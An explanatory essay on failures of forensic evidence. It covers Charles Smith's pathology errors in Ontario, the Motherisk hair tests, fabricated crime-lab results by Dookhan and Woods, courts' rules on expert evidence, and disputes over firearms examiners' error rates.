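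A bigger warning came from the case of Jenna, a two-year-old who died of abdominal injuries in January 1997. Her mother, Brenda Waudby, had looked after her until 5 p.m. that day, and a babysitter then took over, so the timing of the injuries was crucial. Smith first told police that the injuries were a few hours old, which pointed to the babysitter. A month later he said they had happened within 24 hours of death. The police took this to mean about 24 hours before death and charged Waudby with murder. After a surgeon consulted by the defense challenged the timing, Smith agreed that the fatal injuries dated from that evening. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge in 1999.

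By then Waudby had pleaded guilty to an earlier act of child abuse. The plea was based on rib fractures that experts thought had begun to heal. Pollanen later found no sign of healing, which meant the fractures had happened around the time of death. Because Waudby pleaded guilty, no trial judge had to decide whether the evidence was reliable. A defendant who pleads guilty can lose the benefit of gatekeeping even if no judge makes a mistake.

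In November 2001 the deputy chief coroner, James Cairns, learned that Smith had given a dubious explanation for a hair he had kept from Jenna's autopsy, and Cairns told Young. The following April, Young nevertheless sent the province's medical regulator a letter supporting Smith, which Smith's lawyer had drafted. By then Smith had stopped performing autopsies in criminally suspicious cases, but he remained the unit's nominal head until 2004.

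The Affected Families Group argued that the coroner's office had invested too much in Smith's reputation to judge him objectively. Goudge's report held the senior officials responsible as well as Smith, and in the inquiry's *Commissioner's Statement on Release of the Report* (2008), he called the scandal "equally the story of failed oversight".

### The review of 45 cases

In 2005 a new chief coroner, Barry McLellan, ordered a review of Smith's 45 criminally suspicious cases from 1991 to 2001. Five forensic pathologists from outside Ontario's system examined them, and in April 2007 McLellan announced that the reviewers had disputed Smith's opinion in 20. Courts had convicted people in at least 12 of those 20 cases.

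The reviewers therefore disagreed with Smith 44 percent of the time. That figure cannot be applied to his autopsies in general, because the review left out his routine work and concentrated on cases that are often unusually difficult. A wrong opinion about a death also does not prove that the defendant was innocent. But unlike a list of exonerations, the review covered all the suspicious cases.

Goudge examined 18 of the cases in detail. He found that Smith had overstated his certainty and testified about matters far outside pathology. For example, Smith had described the typical baby shaker's sex and motives and the times of day when shaking was most likely, which he called "the poison hours". Smith also admitted that when he started out, he thought his job was to support the prosecution.

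The Court of Appeal overturned more convictions after the report. In 2009 it acquitted Sherry Sherret-Robinson, who had been convicted ten years earlier of killing her infant son, as the Red Deer Advocate's *Appeal Court acquits mom in baby death* reports. Experts who re-examined the boy's exhumed body concluded that all his injuries were either consistent with accidental suffocation or caused by Smith's autopsy, according to Law Times' *Concerns over experts remain despite acquittal*. In 2016 the court acquitted Maria Shepherd, who had pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 1992 because she saw little hope of overcoming Smith's evidence.

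### "Think dirty" and contextual bias

The coroner's office had told people investigating child deaths to "think dirty", meaning to suspect abuse until the evidence ruled it out. This was meant to stop killers from escaping detection, but under that approach any death that medicine can't explain will look like a homicide.

Smith reviewed the death of a baby named Nicholas and attributed it to a blow to the head "in the absence of an alternate explanation". He relied on brain swelling, an enlarged head, separated skull joints, a suspected broken jaw and a scalp injury. After an exhumation, it turned out that the jaw wasn't broken and there was another explanation for the size of the head. Smith still told a child protection agency that he was 99 percent sure the death wasn't accidental. He also swore in an affidavit that the skull joints were "widely split", although a radiologist had described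 the separation as mild.

This is partly an example of contextual bias, in which information about a case influences how an expert reads the physical evidence. A confession, a police theory or a colleague's opinion can make an ambiguous mark look like an injury, even to an honest expert.

Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian studied this problem in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), using DNA data from a gang rape case in the American state of Georgia. The evidence was a mixture of several people's DNA, which can be hard to interpret because the analyst must decide which genetic markers belong together and whether any are missing. The original analysts knew that one man had accepted a plea deal and implicated the others. They concluded that they could not exclude one of the suspects as a contributor.

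Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. Only one agreed with the original conclusion. Twelve excluded the suspect, and four called the evidence inconclusive.

The experiment doesn't prove that the plea deal caused the difference, because the original analysts worked in a different laboratory and may have followed different rules, and the researchers didn't randomly assign some of the 17 to hear about the accusation. The disagreement among the 17 does show that the evidence left a lot of room for judgment, which is where bias can do the most damage. Faint bruises on an exhumed body probably allow even more disagreement than DNA mixtures do.

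A DNA analyst can interpret a mixture without knowing about a confession, but pathologists are harder to shield from case information because they may need to know where the body lay or whether anyone attempted resuscitation. Goudge accepted this difficulty and told pathologists to "think truth" instead, following the evidence even if they had to call the cause of death undetermined. That is better advice, but biased people rarely know they are biased. It would help more if pathologists recorded what they saw before learning what the police suspected, and if a second pathologist reviewed the photographs and slides without knowing the first one's conclusion.

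### What Canadian judges were supposed to do

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the modern test for expert evidence in *R. v. Mohan* in May 1994, four months before the Mullins-Johnson verdict. The evidence must be relevant and necessary to help the judge or jury, it must come from a properly qualified expert, and no other rule may exclude it. In *Mohan*, a psychiatrist wanted to testify that a doctor accused of sexually abusing patients didn't fit the profile of an abuser. The psychiatrist had treated only three doctors who had committed such abuse and knew of no research on the subject. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony.

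None of the four requirements explicitly includes reliability. The Court said judges should give novel science special scrutiny, but nobody considered pathology novel, and Smith's credentials made him look qualified.

In *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), the Court moved closer to the American test in *Daubert*. A defense psychiatrist had used a device that measures sexual arousal to suggest that the accused was not the sort of man who would abuse young boys. Therapists commonly used the device in treatment, but it had a high error rate, and the psychiatrist wouldn't or couldn't share the underlying data. The Court upheld the exclusion and warned judges not to admit weak evidence on the theory that its flaws affect only its weight. In 2007, in *R. v. Trochym*, it added that a technique courts once accepted can become inadmissible when new research undermines it.

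In *The Role of the Court*, the chapter of the inquiry's report about judges, Goudge argued that these cases required a minimum level of reliability for all scientific evidence, whether new or old. He recommended that judges define an expert's field at the start of the trial and stop the expert from straying outside it. They should also examine the particular opinion as well as the witness and the field. His questions for judges included these:

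- Can the expert connect the opinion to a theory or technique that somebody has tested, or to a suitable substitute for testing?
- Has the expert seriously considered other explanations?
- Can other experts examine the underlying evidence?
- Does the expert's language reflect how uncertain or disputed the science is?
- Can the expert explain the opinion well enough for the judge or jury to evaluate it?

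A judge can admit part of an expert's opinion and exclude the rest, for example by letting a pathologist describe the injuries but not name a cause of death. Goudge also wanted experts to write in plain language and judges to rule in advance on phrases such as "consistent with", which a juror may hear as "proves".

Goudge conceded that nobody can measure most pathologists' error rates, because there is usually no way to confirm the true cause of a death. His list therefore allows substitutes for testing. Gary Edmond, a law professor who advised the inquiry, warned judges not to use such substitutes to excuse a failure to test. This matters because a confident expert can explain a wrong conclusion clearly and in good order. Still, Smith would have struggled with several of Goudge's questions, especially in the Timmins case, where he dismissed the evidence for a fall.

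A more serious weakness of Goudge's approach is that an expert with an intimidating reputation may get the least scrutiny. Goudge said that judges remain responsible for admissibility even when nobody objects, but that the lack of an objection should weigh heavily in how closely they examine the testimony. Defense lawyers often failed to challenge Smith, partly because they couldn't find experts who would.

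The Supreme Court tightened the test in *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton Co.* (2015). Judges now first apply the four Mohan requirements and, if the science is novel or contested, also ask whether it is reliable. They then weigh the benefits of the evidence against its risks. The Court also held that an expert who is unable or unwilling to be impartial isn't properly qualified. Serious bias can therefore make an expert's testimony inadmissible, but the Court expected judges to exclude experts on this ground only in very clear cases.

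*White Burgess* remains the leading case, and courts have used it to reject an experienced witness. In 2017 Ontario's Court of Appeal overturned Warren Abbey's murder conviction after new evidence undermined the testimony of Mark Totten, a sociologist who had told the jury what a teardrop tattoo meant to gang members. Totten had relied on his own interviews with gang members but described that research inaccurately, and the court found his testimony too unreliable to admit. Canadian judges now have clearer authority to exclude someone like Smith, but they still need somebody to show them that the science is contested.

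### Motherisk

After the inquiry, Ontario passed a law in 2009 that created a provincial forensic pathology service and a council to oversee death investigations. The medical regulator revoked Smith's license in 2011. In 2019, the province's auditor general found that the council wasn't carrying out its role effectively.

Smith's former hospital ran another unreliable forensic service, the Motherisk laboratory, which tested hair for traces of drugs and alcohol. Child protection agencies used the results to decide whether parents were fit to keep their children. Between 2005 and 2015, the laboratory tested more than 24,000 hair samples from over 16,000 people for child protection cases.

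Until 2010 the Motherisk laboratory usually relied on an immunoassay, a screening test whose antibodies react to a drug or to chemicals that resemble it. Forensic laboratories treat a positive screen as preliminary and confirm it with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules much more precisely. Motherisk often reported screening results without confirming them. In 2014 the Court of Appeal set aside Tamara Broomfield's convictions for giving her young son cocaine, after another toxicologist challenged the laboratory's methods.

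The province then asked Susan Lang, a retired appeal judge, to review the laboratory. Lang reported in December 2015 that its hair tests were inadequate and unreliable for use in child protection and criminal cases. The laboratory's leaders lacked forensic training, and the hospital had not supervised its forensic work properly. A later commission, led by Judge Judith Beaman, examined almost 1,300 child protection cases and reported in 2018 that the tests had substantially affected the outcome in 56. Some of the children had been adopted years earlier, and courts could rarely return them to their parents.

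Motherisk is strong evidence that Ontario learned too narrow a lesson from Smith. The hospital already knew that a respected clinical department could produce bad forensic evidence, and Goudge had warned judges in 2008 that a method good enough for treating patients might not be good enough for court. Yet the laboratory kept reporting unconfirmed screening results for about two more years. To dispute a result, parents needed their own toxicologist, and many couldn't afford one. Family courts had also been accepting Motherisk's results for years.

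## Invented results in crime laboratories

Motherisk's screening test was too weak for the way courts used it. Crime laboratories have also had the opposite problem, in which the method is sound but the analyst's report is false. Mass spectrometry identifies cocaine very reliably, and nuclear DNA analysis was the only method that the 2009 National Academies report assessed favorably. A judge who examined either method under Daubert would rightly admit it.

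Rule 702 also requires the expert to apply the method reliably, which in principle rules out testimony from an analyst who skips the test. The National Academies advise judges that even an expert with good credentials must show reliable application through documentation. But the analyst writes that documentation, and if a chemist invents a result, the paperwork can look just like that for a real one. A hearing on the method won't reveal the difference.

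Reporting the result of a test that nobody did is called dry-labbing. Reports can be false for other reasons too:

- An error is an honest mistake, such as swapping two tubes.
- Tampering means changing the physical sample, or the data from it, to get a different result.
- Concealment means leaving out a genuine result because it is inconvenient.

Invented results, tampered samples and concealed results each need a different check. Retesting a sample will expose an invented result if the analyst guessed wrong, but if the analyst added cocaine to the sample, a second test will find cocaine. To discover a concealed result, somebody has to look at the original data.

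### Zain and Gilchrist

Fred Zain tested blood and semen for the West Virginia State Police from 1977 to 1989, then moved to a laboratory in San Antonio, Texas. In the mid-1980s two colleagues complained that he was recording results from test plates that looked blank to them, but he kept his job. The state investigated him only after DNA testing cleared Glen Woodall, whom Zain's testimony had helped convict of two rapes. In 1993 West Virginia's highest court ruled that judges should treat all the evidence Zain had given in the state's criminal cases as invalid.

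Joyce Gilchrist, the Oklahoma City police chemist who kept notes from the FBI's hair course, also concealed results. At Alfred Mitchell's murder trial, her testimony linked him to a sexual assault on the victim. The jury never heard that FBI DNA tests had pointed away from him, and a federal appeals court overturned his death sentence in 2001. John Wilson, a Kansas City chemist, had filed a complaint about her work in 1987. The police department fired her in 2001, after DNA testing freed Jeffrey Pierce, who had spent 15 years in prison for a rape he didn't commit.

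### Annie Dookhan

Annie Dookhan joined the Hinton state laboratory in Boston in 2003. Police sent the laboratory suspected drugs, and two chemists handled each sample. The first weighed it and ran quick tests, such as adding a chemical that changes color or looking for characteristic crystals under a microscope. The first chemist then prepared a small portion for the second, who confirmed the result by machine.

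Dookhan's co-workers later told the state police that she got through more than 500 samples a month, while a typical chemist got through 50 to 150. Over 21 working days, 500 samples is about 24 a day, or one every 20 minutes for eight hours, with no time left for paperwork or court. One colleague said he never saw her at a microscope. In 2010 her supervisors reviewed her paperwork, which she had written herself, but didn't retest any of her samples.

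In June 2011 Dookhan took 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out, then forged a colleague's initials in the log. Managers stopped her from testing drugs, but prosecutors did not hear about it for more than six months. The state police took over the laboratory in the summer of 2012 and began interviewing its chemists. That August, Dookhan confessed to dry-labbing for two or three years. She had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few of them, and reported results for all of them.

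Dookhan also admitted that she had sometimes turned a negative sample into a positive one. The second chemist was a poor safeguard because the machine gave an accurate reading of whatever Dookhan had put in the vial.

In November 2013 she pleaded guilty to 27 charges, including evidence tampering, obstruction of justice, perjury and falsely claiming a master's degree. A judge sentenced her to three to five years in prison. The state's inspector general later called her the only bad actor at the laboratory but also blamed its managers for failing to supervise her.

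The people she had helped convict waited much longer for relief. In January 2017 the state's highest court, in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney*, declined to throw out all the convictions at once. It told prosecutors to identify the ones they could prove again without Dookhan's work and to drop the rest. Prosecutors tried to keep only a few hundred, and that April the court dismissed more than 21,000 cases.

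Most of Dookhan's invented results were probably true, so the 21,000 people were not necessarily innocent. When police seize a bag of white powder that they think is cocaine, they are usually right, so a chemist who writes "cocaine" without testing it will usually be right too. This also makes dry-labbing hard to detect, and nobody could tell which of Dookhan's invented results were false.

### Missy Woods

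Yvonne "Missy" Woods analyzed DNA for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) for 29 years. Unlike Dookhan, she generally ran the tests. She changed the data that would have shown that something had gone wrong, but the bureau's internal investigation found that she hadn't falsified DNA matches, according to Forensic Magazine's *New Report Shows Colorado Forensic Investigator Omitted Facts, Tampered With DNA*.

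Before producing a DNA profile, an analyst measures how much human DNA a sample contains and how much of it is male. Each batch includes reagent blanks, which are tubes that go through the whole process with the chemicals but no evidence. If a blank contains DNA, the batch may have been contaminated, and the DNA in the evidence samples might have come from the same source. The analyst then has to stop and find the cause, which takes time.

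The instrument's results go into a spreadsheet at the push of a button, and nobody needs to type or paste anything. Hassenstab (2024), in *Report of Investigation*, the bureau's internal affairs report, describes how reviewers compared Woods's spreadsheets with what remained of the instrument's own records. By February 2024 they had found these problems, among others:

- In 443 cases, the spreadsheet gave a different amount of DNA in the blanks from the instrument's record, sometimes lower by several orders of magnitude.
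- In 153 cases, a blank was missing one of two measurements that the instrument always produces together.
- In 24 cases, Woods had rerun an entire batch and left the first run, in which the blanks contained DNA, out of the file.
- In 8 cases, she had reported no male DNA when there was some, though too little to interpret.

Reviewers also suspected that she had diluted or replaced some of the blanks. Some of these changes could have hurt defendants, who never learned of possible contamination, and others could have hurt victims. In the last group, analysts might have been able to do more with the male DNA once police had a suspect to compare it with, but a report of "no male DNA" gave them no reason to try.

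A colleague first questioned Woods's testing in 2014. The best chance to stop her came on a Friday afternoon in July 2018, when she asked another colleague to review a batch from a cold-case murder by the end of the day. The reviewer noticed that some values were missing and found them in the instrument's raw data. Notes from that month record an account that Woods had deleted the values to avoid extra work on a blank. Managers took her off casework, but she was back by November, and the formal review of the incident lasted until 2021. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that nobody told the bureau's director the results.

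The reviewer had suggested exporting the results straight from the instrument so that reviewers could compare them with the spreadsheet. Managers didn't adopt this simple fix. She told Hassenstab that she had checked the raw data only that once, because she was suspicious.

In September 2023, an intern began studying how useful certain swabs in sexual assault kits were. While entering old data, the intern noticed a 2018 sample missing one of its paired measurements and asked a supervisor about it. Within ten days, reviewers had found more than 30 cases with apparently deleted data.

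### Where the Colorado cases stand

Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant (ABC News, *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal*, 2026). On September 8 a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison. Three days later, Vaccarelli's *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs* (2026) reported that the director had admitted the bureau overlooked the warning signs for years.

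The count of affected cases has grown from 652, which CNN (2024) reported for 2008 to 2023, to at least 1,045. The true number may be higher, because the laboratory had not backed up all the data on its instruments and staff had deleted some during routine maintenance. As a result, reviewers have no original data to compare with Woods's version for much of the work since August 2019.

According to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), a court has overturned at least one murder conviction, that of Michael Clark, who left prison in 2025. Prosecutors want to retry him. In two other homicide cases, they offered lighter plea deals because they feared Woods's involvement would lead to acquittals. State officials think the response could cost more than $11 million.

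Colorado's courts now have to decide who should bear the consequences of the missing data. In August 2026 Judge Vicente Vigil dismissed a child sexual assault case against Daniel Eatinger for what he considered outrageous government misconduct. Prosecutors objected that they had retested the DNA and no longer relied on any of Woods's work. All 23 of the state's elected district attorneys argue that a judge can't dismiss a case to punish an agency unless the misconduct injured the defendant. The state's supreme court will hear arguments on January 13, 2027, according to Focal News' *Colorado Supreme Court to weigh Weld County DNA dismissal* (2026).

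The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the same court to go further and make the state prove that Woods did not tamper with the evidence in a case, instead of making each defendant prove that she did, according to Focal News' *ACLU Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado DNA Scandal, Alleges Years-Long Cover-Up* (2026). It also accuses supervisors of a cover-up, according to CBS News' *ACLU alleges years-long cover-up in Colorado DNA scandal*. The bureau says courts should decide such questions case by case.

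The prosecutors have the better argument where a clean retest exists, because the new result doesn't depend on Woods's honesty. The ACLU's proposal is fairer where neither the sample nor the original data survives, because a defendant can't prove that somebody altered a number when the state has deleted the only record of the original.

### What the warnings had in common

In all four scandals, a chemist or DNA analyst had complained long before the authorities acted. The delay was roughly eight years for Zain, 14 for Gilchrist and nine for Woods. It was shorter for Dookhan, whose supervisors were looking at her paperwork two years before she confessed.

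Managers had reasons not to listen, since laboratories have backlogs and an analyst who clears cases quickly makes everyone's job easier. The Denver Post quotes Jan Girten, a former deputy director of the Colorado laboratories, who "often wondered how she could be so efficient" and kept asking Woods to teach new scientists to work the same way. Woods always refused. A laboratory could flag anyone whose output is several times the average and retest some of that person's samples. High output doesn't prove fraud, since some people work faster or get simpler cases, but comparing output is an easy way to decide whose work to check.

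In most of these cases, evidence that the analyst didn't control finally exposed the fraud. DNA testing of old samples contradicted Zain and Gilchrist. The intern in Colorado had data that Woods had edited, but Woods had carelessly left a combination of numbers that the instrument couldn't have produced. If Woods had deleted both measurements, or typed in plausible ones, the intern might not have noticed anything wrong.

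### Accreditation, second reviews and kept samples

An accredited laboratory has satisfied an outside body that it has suitable written procedures, trained staff and working equipment, and that it follows its own rules. Dookhan's laboratory was not accredited. Colorado's had been accredited since 2004 and passed an on-site assessment in April 2023, five months before the intern's discovery. Accreditation probably prevents some errors, but assessors mostly examine procedures and records, and an analyst who falsifies records can make them look compliant.

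Second reviews have a similar weakness. Colorado required another scientist to review each batch, but the reviewer normally worked from the spreadsheet that Woods had edited. According to Hassenstab's report, one DNA specialist thought reviewers should ideally have noticed missing values but could not have detected altered ones. A review is much stronger if the reviewer starts from the instrument's own file, as the 2018 reviewer did.

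Keeping samples lets a different laboratory repeat the test, which is how prosecutors hoped to save the Eatinger case. Retesting doesn't always work, because testing can use up a small DNA sample, police often destroy drugs once a case is over, and a sample that somebody has tampered with may produce the same wrong result. Original data costs almost nothing to store, so laboratories have little excuse for deleting it.

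### Blind tests in Houston

Most laboratories also give their analysts proficiency tests, but the analysts usually know they are being tested. The National Academies warn that existing tests for feature comparison don't resemble real crime-scene samples, a problem that also affects commercial tests for firearms examiners. For detecting fraud, the bigger problem is that an analyst who invents results in casework can still do the proficiency test properly.

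Houston has tried to solve the problem of dry-labbing, or inventing results. An outside investigator, Michael Bromwich, had found that two drug analysts in the city's old police laboratory did this on several occasions. In 2014 an independent body, the Houston Forensic Science Center, took over the work, and the following year it began blind proficiency testing. Its quality staff prepare samples with known answers, package them like real evidence, and send them in with ordinary casework. Analysts know that some cases are tests but not which ones.

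Callan Hundl and colleagues at the center reported in 2020 that staff had submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognized only 51 as tests. The disguise therefore worked in about 94 percent of the completed cases, contrary to the common objection that analysts would see through it. This figure does not measure how often the analysts got the right answer.

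Blind tests catch more fraud when they use samples that a chemist is likely to guess wrong. Suppose a chemist invents half of all results and guesses correctly 90 percent of the time. An ordinary blind sample will catch him only if he invents that result and guesses wrong, which happens 5 percent of the time. After 20 such samples, there is still a 36 percent chance that he hasn't been caught. But if every blind sample is a harmless powder that looks like cocaine, he will guess wrong whenever he doesn't test it. Each sample then has a 50 percent chance of catching him, and five samples have a 97 percent chance.

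Blind tests are less useful against someone like Woods, who apparently reported correct DNA profiles while hiding problems with the blanks. She could have passed a test that checked only her final answer, so the testers would also have to compare her file with the instrument's data. A blind program also requires staff and police cooperation, and the laboratory has to keep fictitious DNA profiles out of real databases. These burdens are real but small compared with the $11 million that Colorado may spend on one analyst.

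### The right to question the analyst

The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. For years, prosecutors in many states proved that a substance was a drug by giving the jury a signed certificate. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that such a certificate is testimony, so the defendant may insist on questioning the analyst. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific tests didn't require cross-examination. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that cross-examination could expose both dishonest and incompetent analysts. The certificates in the case came from the Hinton laboratory, where Dookhan was working when the Court ruled.

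Prosecutors then looked for ways to use a substitute when the original analyst was unavailable. Arizona charged Jason Smith with drug offenses, and the analyst who had tested the drugs left the laboratory before his trial. Another analyst read her notes and told the jury that, in his opinion, the samples contained illegal drugs. Arizona's courts allowed this because an expert may explain the basis for an opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). It reasoned that the substitute's opinion supported the prosecution's case only if the notes were true, so the prosecution was in effect using the absent analyst's statements as evidence. The Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether the notes counted as testimony under the Sixth Amendment.

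*Smith* matters for dry-labbing because a substitute analyst can't tell from the notes whether the first analyst invented them. He would repeat a false result believing it was true, and cross-examining him wouldn't reveal the fabrication.

Even so, questioning the real analyst is weak protection against a good liar. Dookhan testified in court, and nobody exposed her there. To contradict the analyst, a defense lawyer needs evidence such as the raw data or an independent test, and few lawyers ask for either in a routine drug case. The prospect of cross-examination might even encourage analysts to hide problems. During Woods's interview, one investigator suggested that she might have altered records to avoid questions from defense lawyers and their experts.

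Most defendants never get to cross-examine the analyst at trial. The Supreme Court noted in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012) that 94 percent of state convictions come from guilty pleas. A man facing a drug charge may be offered a few months in jail if he pleads guilty, but risk several years if he goes to trial. He may not know for certain what was in the bag. To use his right under *Melendez-Diaz* to question the chemist, he would have to turn down the offer and risk the longer sentence on the chance that the chemist was lying.

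## Matching bullets to guns: a live dispute over error rates

A firearms examiner can work honestly, follow every procedure and still link a bullet to the wrong gun. Unlike bite-mark examiners, firearms examiners have taken part in large tests that measure how often this happens. But scientists and examiners disagree about how to score "inconclusive" answers. In one of the best-known tests, the error rate is 1 percent or 35 percent, depending on how those answers are scored.

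### How examiners compare marks

The barrel of a rifle or handgun has spiral grooves that make the bullet spin. As the National Academies explain, the grooves and the raised "lands" between them press their shape into the bullet as it passes through the barrel. The caliber, the number and width of the grooves, and the direction of the twist are class characteristics, which all guns of one design share. If the marks on a bullet have a right-hand twist and the suspect's gun has a left-hand one, that gun didn't fire it. Comparing class characteristics is less controversial than other parts of the work.

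Examiners also compare much finer marks. Cutting tools leave tiny imperfections inside a barrel, and wear and rust add more, so the barrel scratches fine lines into each bullet. Firing also drives the cartridge case, the metal shell that holds the powder, back against the gun's breech. The breech stamps marks into the base of the case, and the firing pin leaves a mark too.

To compare bullets, the examiner fires the suspect's gun into a water tank or a box of cotton. The examiner puts the test bullet and the crime-scene bullet under a split-view microscope and turns them until the lines align as well as they can. The examiner then reports an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result.

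Examiners assume that the finest marks on a bullet are unique to one gun, but nobody has the statistics to support this. A flaw in a cutting tool can leave the same mark in many barrels, and an examiner who mistakes such a mark for a unique one could pick the wrong gun from the same production run.

### "Sufficient agreement"

The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the field's main professional body, lets an examiner identify a gun when the marks show "sufficient agreement". Agreement is sufficient if it exceeds the best agreement known between marks from different tools and is consistent with the agreement seen between marks from the same tool. AFTE says the chance that another tool made the mark is then so remote that it is a "practical impossibility".

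PCAST called AFTE's identification standard circular because examiners may declare a common source when the marks agree sufficiently, and agreement is sufficient when they are convinced that a different source is extremely unlikely. AFTE itself describes the judgment as subjective.

The standard's "best agreement known" between different guns could be a real benchmark if somebody had measured the closest resemblance ever found, because examiners could then check each new pair against it. In practice they rely on their training and on the pairs they remember, so two examiners may be using different benchmarks. Computers might eventually supply a common one. PCAST cited a small study that scored the similarity of 90 cartridge cases from ten pistol slides, and the scores for same-gun and different-gun pairs didn't overlap.

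Examiners could be accurate even if their standard is vague, just as people recognize their friends' faces without being able to state a rule for doing it. In 2009 the head of the FBI's firearms unit wrote that a qualified examiner "will rarely if ever commit a false-positive error", and he could cite studies with almost no errors. But the tests in most of those studies were much easier than casework.

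### Closed and open sets

In a closed-set study, researchers give examiners test fires from several guns and a set of bullets that all came from those guns. An examiner can get a perfect score by pairing each bullet with the closest test fire. In casework, the gun that fired the bullet may not be in the laboratory, so the closest match may be wrong.

In the four closed-set studies PCAST reviewed, examiners gave 10,230 answers, of which two were wrong and 23 were inconclusive. The Miami-Dade police laboratory then ran a partly open study, in which 165 examiners each received 15 samples, including two from a gun not represented in the test fires. For those two samples, examiners gave 188 correct eliminations, 138 inconclusive answers and 4 false identifications. Of the 192 conclusive answers, 2.1 percent were wrong, roughly 100 times the rate in the closed-set studies.

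In other studies, examiners had to sort a pile of samples by gun. If sample A matches B, and B matches C, then A must match C, so examiners could infer some answers from others. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a military laboratory, compared these studies to a Sudoku puzzle, and his center helped pay for a better study.

### The first Ames study

The Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory in Iowa with no ties to law enforcement, ran the new study, reported in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014). The study used cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols. Each of 218 examiners received 15 separate problems and, in each, compared a questioned case with three cases from a known gun. The questioned case came from the known gun in five problems and from a different gun in ten, but the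 examiners didn't know this.

The examiners returned 2,178 answers to the different-gun problems. They correctly eliminated the gun 1,421 times, called the evidence inconclusive 735 times and identified the wrong gun 22 times. (The National Academies' guide for judges prints the total as 2,158, but PCAST and the original report both support 2,178, which is also what the three figures add up to.) These numbers produce three different error rates:

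- Over all the answers, the rate is 22 out of 2,178, or 1.0 percent.
- Over the conclusive answers alone, it is 22 out of 1,443, or 1.5 percent. PCAST preferred this figure, and calculated that the true rate could reasonably be as high as 2.2 percent, or one in 46.
- If inconclusive answers count as errors, it is 757 out of 2,178, or 35 percent.

None of these is a good estimate of any particular examiner's error rate. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Those five had at most 50 different-gun problems between them, so they were wrong on at least 40 percent, while the other examiners were wrong on about one in 1,000. Picking out the worst performers afterwards exaggerates the contrast, but the errors are very unlikely to have been so concentrated by chance alone. A defendant needs to know which kind of examiner handled the evidence, which can't be learned from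 an average.

### How to count an inconclusive answer

Examiners argue that "inconclusive" is often the right answer. A gun may mark one cartridge case clearly and the next poorly, and an examiner who can't see enough detail should say so. Baldwin and colleagues therefore didn't count inconclusive answers as errors. An examiner who gives one also isn't telling a jury that the defendant's gun fired the bullet.

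PCAST left inconclusive answers out when it calculated error rates. To explain why, it imagined a method that gave 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tries. Counting the inconclusive answers would produce an error rate of 1 percent, which would be misleading because every definite answer was wrong. But leaving them out can overstate the error rate when a laboratory discourages eliminations, as some do. If its examiners never eliminate a gun, a single false match in 1,000 different-gun comparisons would give them an error rate of 100 percent, because the other 999 answers would be inconclusive and left out.

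Other critics, including the psychologist Itiel Dror, want to count an inconclusive answer as an error when the samples contained enough information for an elimination. Otherwise, an examiner can avoid every hard question in a study and still get a perfect score. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) points out that researchers almost always score these answers as correct.

The Ames data support part of this criticism. Examiners judged only about 2 percent of the known cartridge cases too poorly marked to use, yet they called 34 percent of the different-gun comparisons inconclusive, compared with 1 percent of the same-gun comparisons. Poor marks can't explain such a large difference. Habit or laboratory policy explains much of it, since 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive" on a different-gun problem, while 45 gave that answer on all ten and accounted for 450 of the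 735 inconclusive answers.

In this study, an inconclusive answer was about 33 times as common for the wrong gun as for the right one. That made it strong evidence in the suspect's favor, though a jury would probably hear it as neutral. Andrew Smith and Gary Wells argued in 2024 that inconclusive reports conceal evidence of innocence in this way.

Still, if examiners behave in casework as they did in the study, their false-match rate is 1.0 percent, not 35 percent. But they might be more willing to declare a match when a detective is waiting for an answer. If one in 20 of the 735 inconclusive answers had become an identification, false matches would have risen from 22 to about 59, or 2.7 percent. Blind tests could show whether this happens in casework. The Food and Drug Administration tells researchers who test medical devices to calculate the results both ways, which is a sensible rule for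 courts too.

### The second Ames study

Firearms comparison failed PCAST's 2016 review because only one well-designed study supported it, and that study had not yet been peer-reviewed. The researchers later published it as *A study of examiner accuracy in cartridge case comparisons. Part 1*. The FBI also paid for a larger study, which its own scientists ran with the Ames Laboratory.

Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, tested 173 examiners on bullets as well as cartridge cases. They deliberately made the comparisons hard by using steel cartridge cases, which many examiners find harder to read than brass, and mostly choosing guns with consecutively made barrels.

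The table shows examiners' answers when the gun was the wrong one. The percentages for the second Ames study are simple proportions. The researchers' own estimates, which account for differences between examiners, are nearly the same.

| Study | False identifications | Inconclusive | Correct eliminations | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, conclusive answers | Error rate, inconclusives as errors |
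|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade | 4 | 138 | 188 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 43% |
| First Ames, cartridge cases | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Second Ames, bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Second Ames, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |

False identifications are fairly consistent across the studies, at about 1 percent of all answers and 2 percent of conclusive ones. But examiners in the second Ames study eliminated the wrong gun for only a third of the bullets. They told the researchers that they normally have the gun and know how much time passed between the shooting and the gun's recovery. Some laboratories forbid eliminations without such information. One examiner wrote of being "very hesitant to eliminate" a sample despite being "very confident" that it came from a different gun.

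That comment helps both sides. It suggests many inconclusive answers would have been eliminations in casework, not false matches. But it also means an examiner may be confident a suspect's gun is the wrong one and still not report it.

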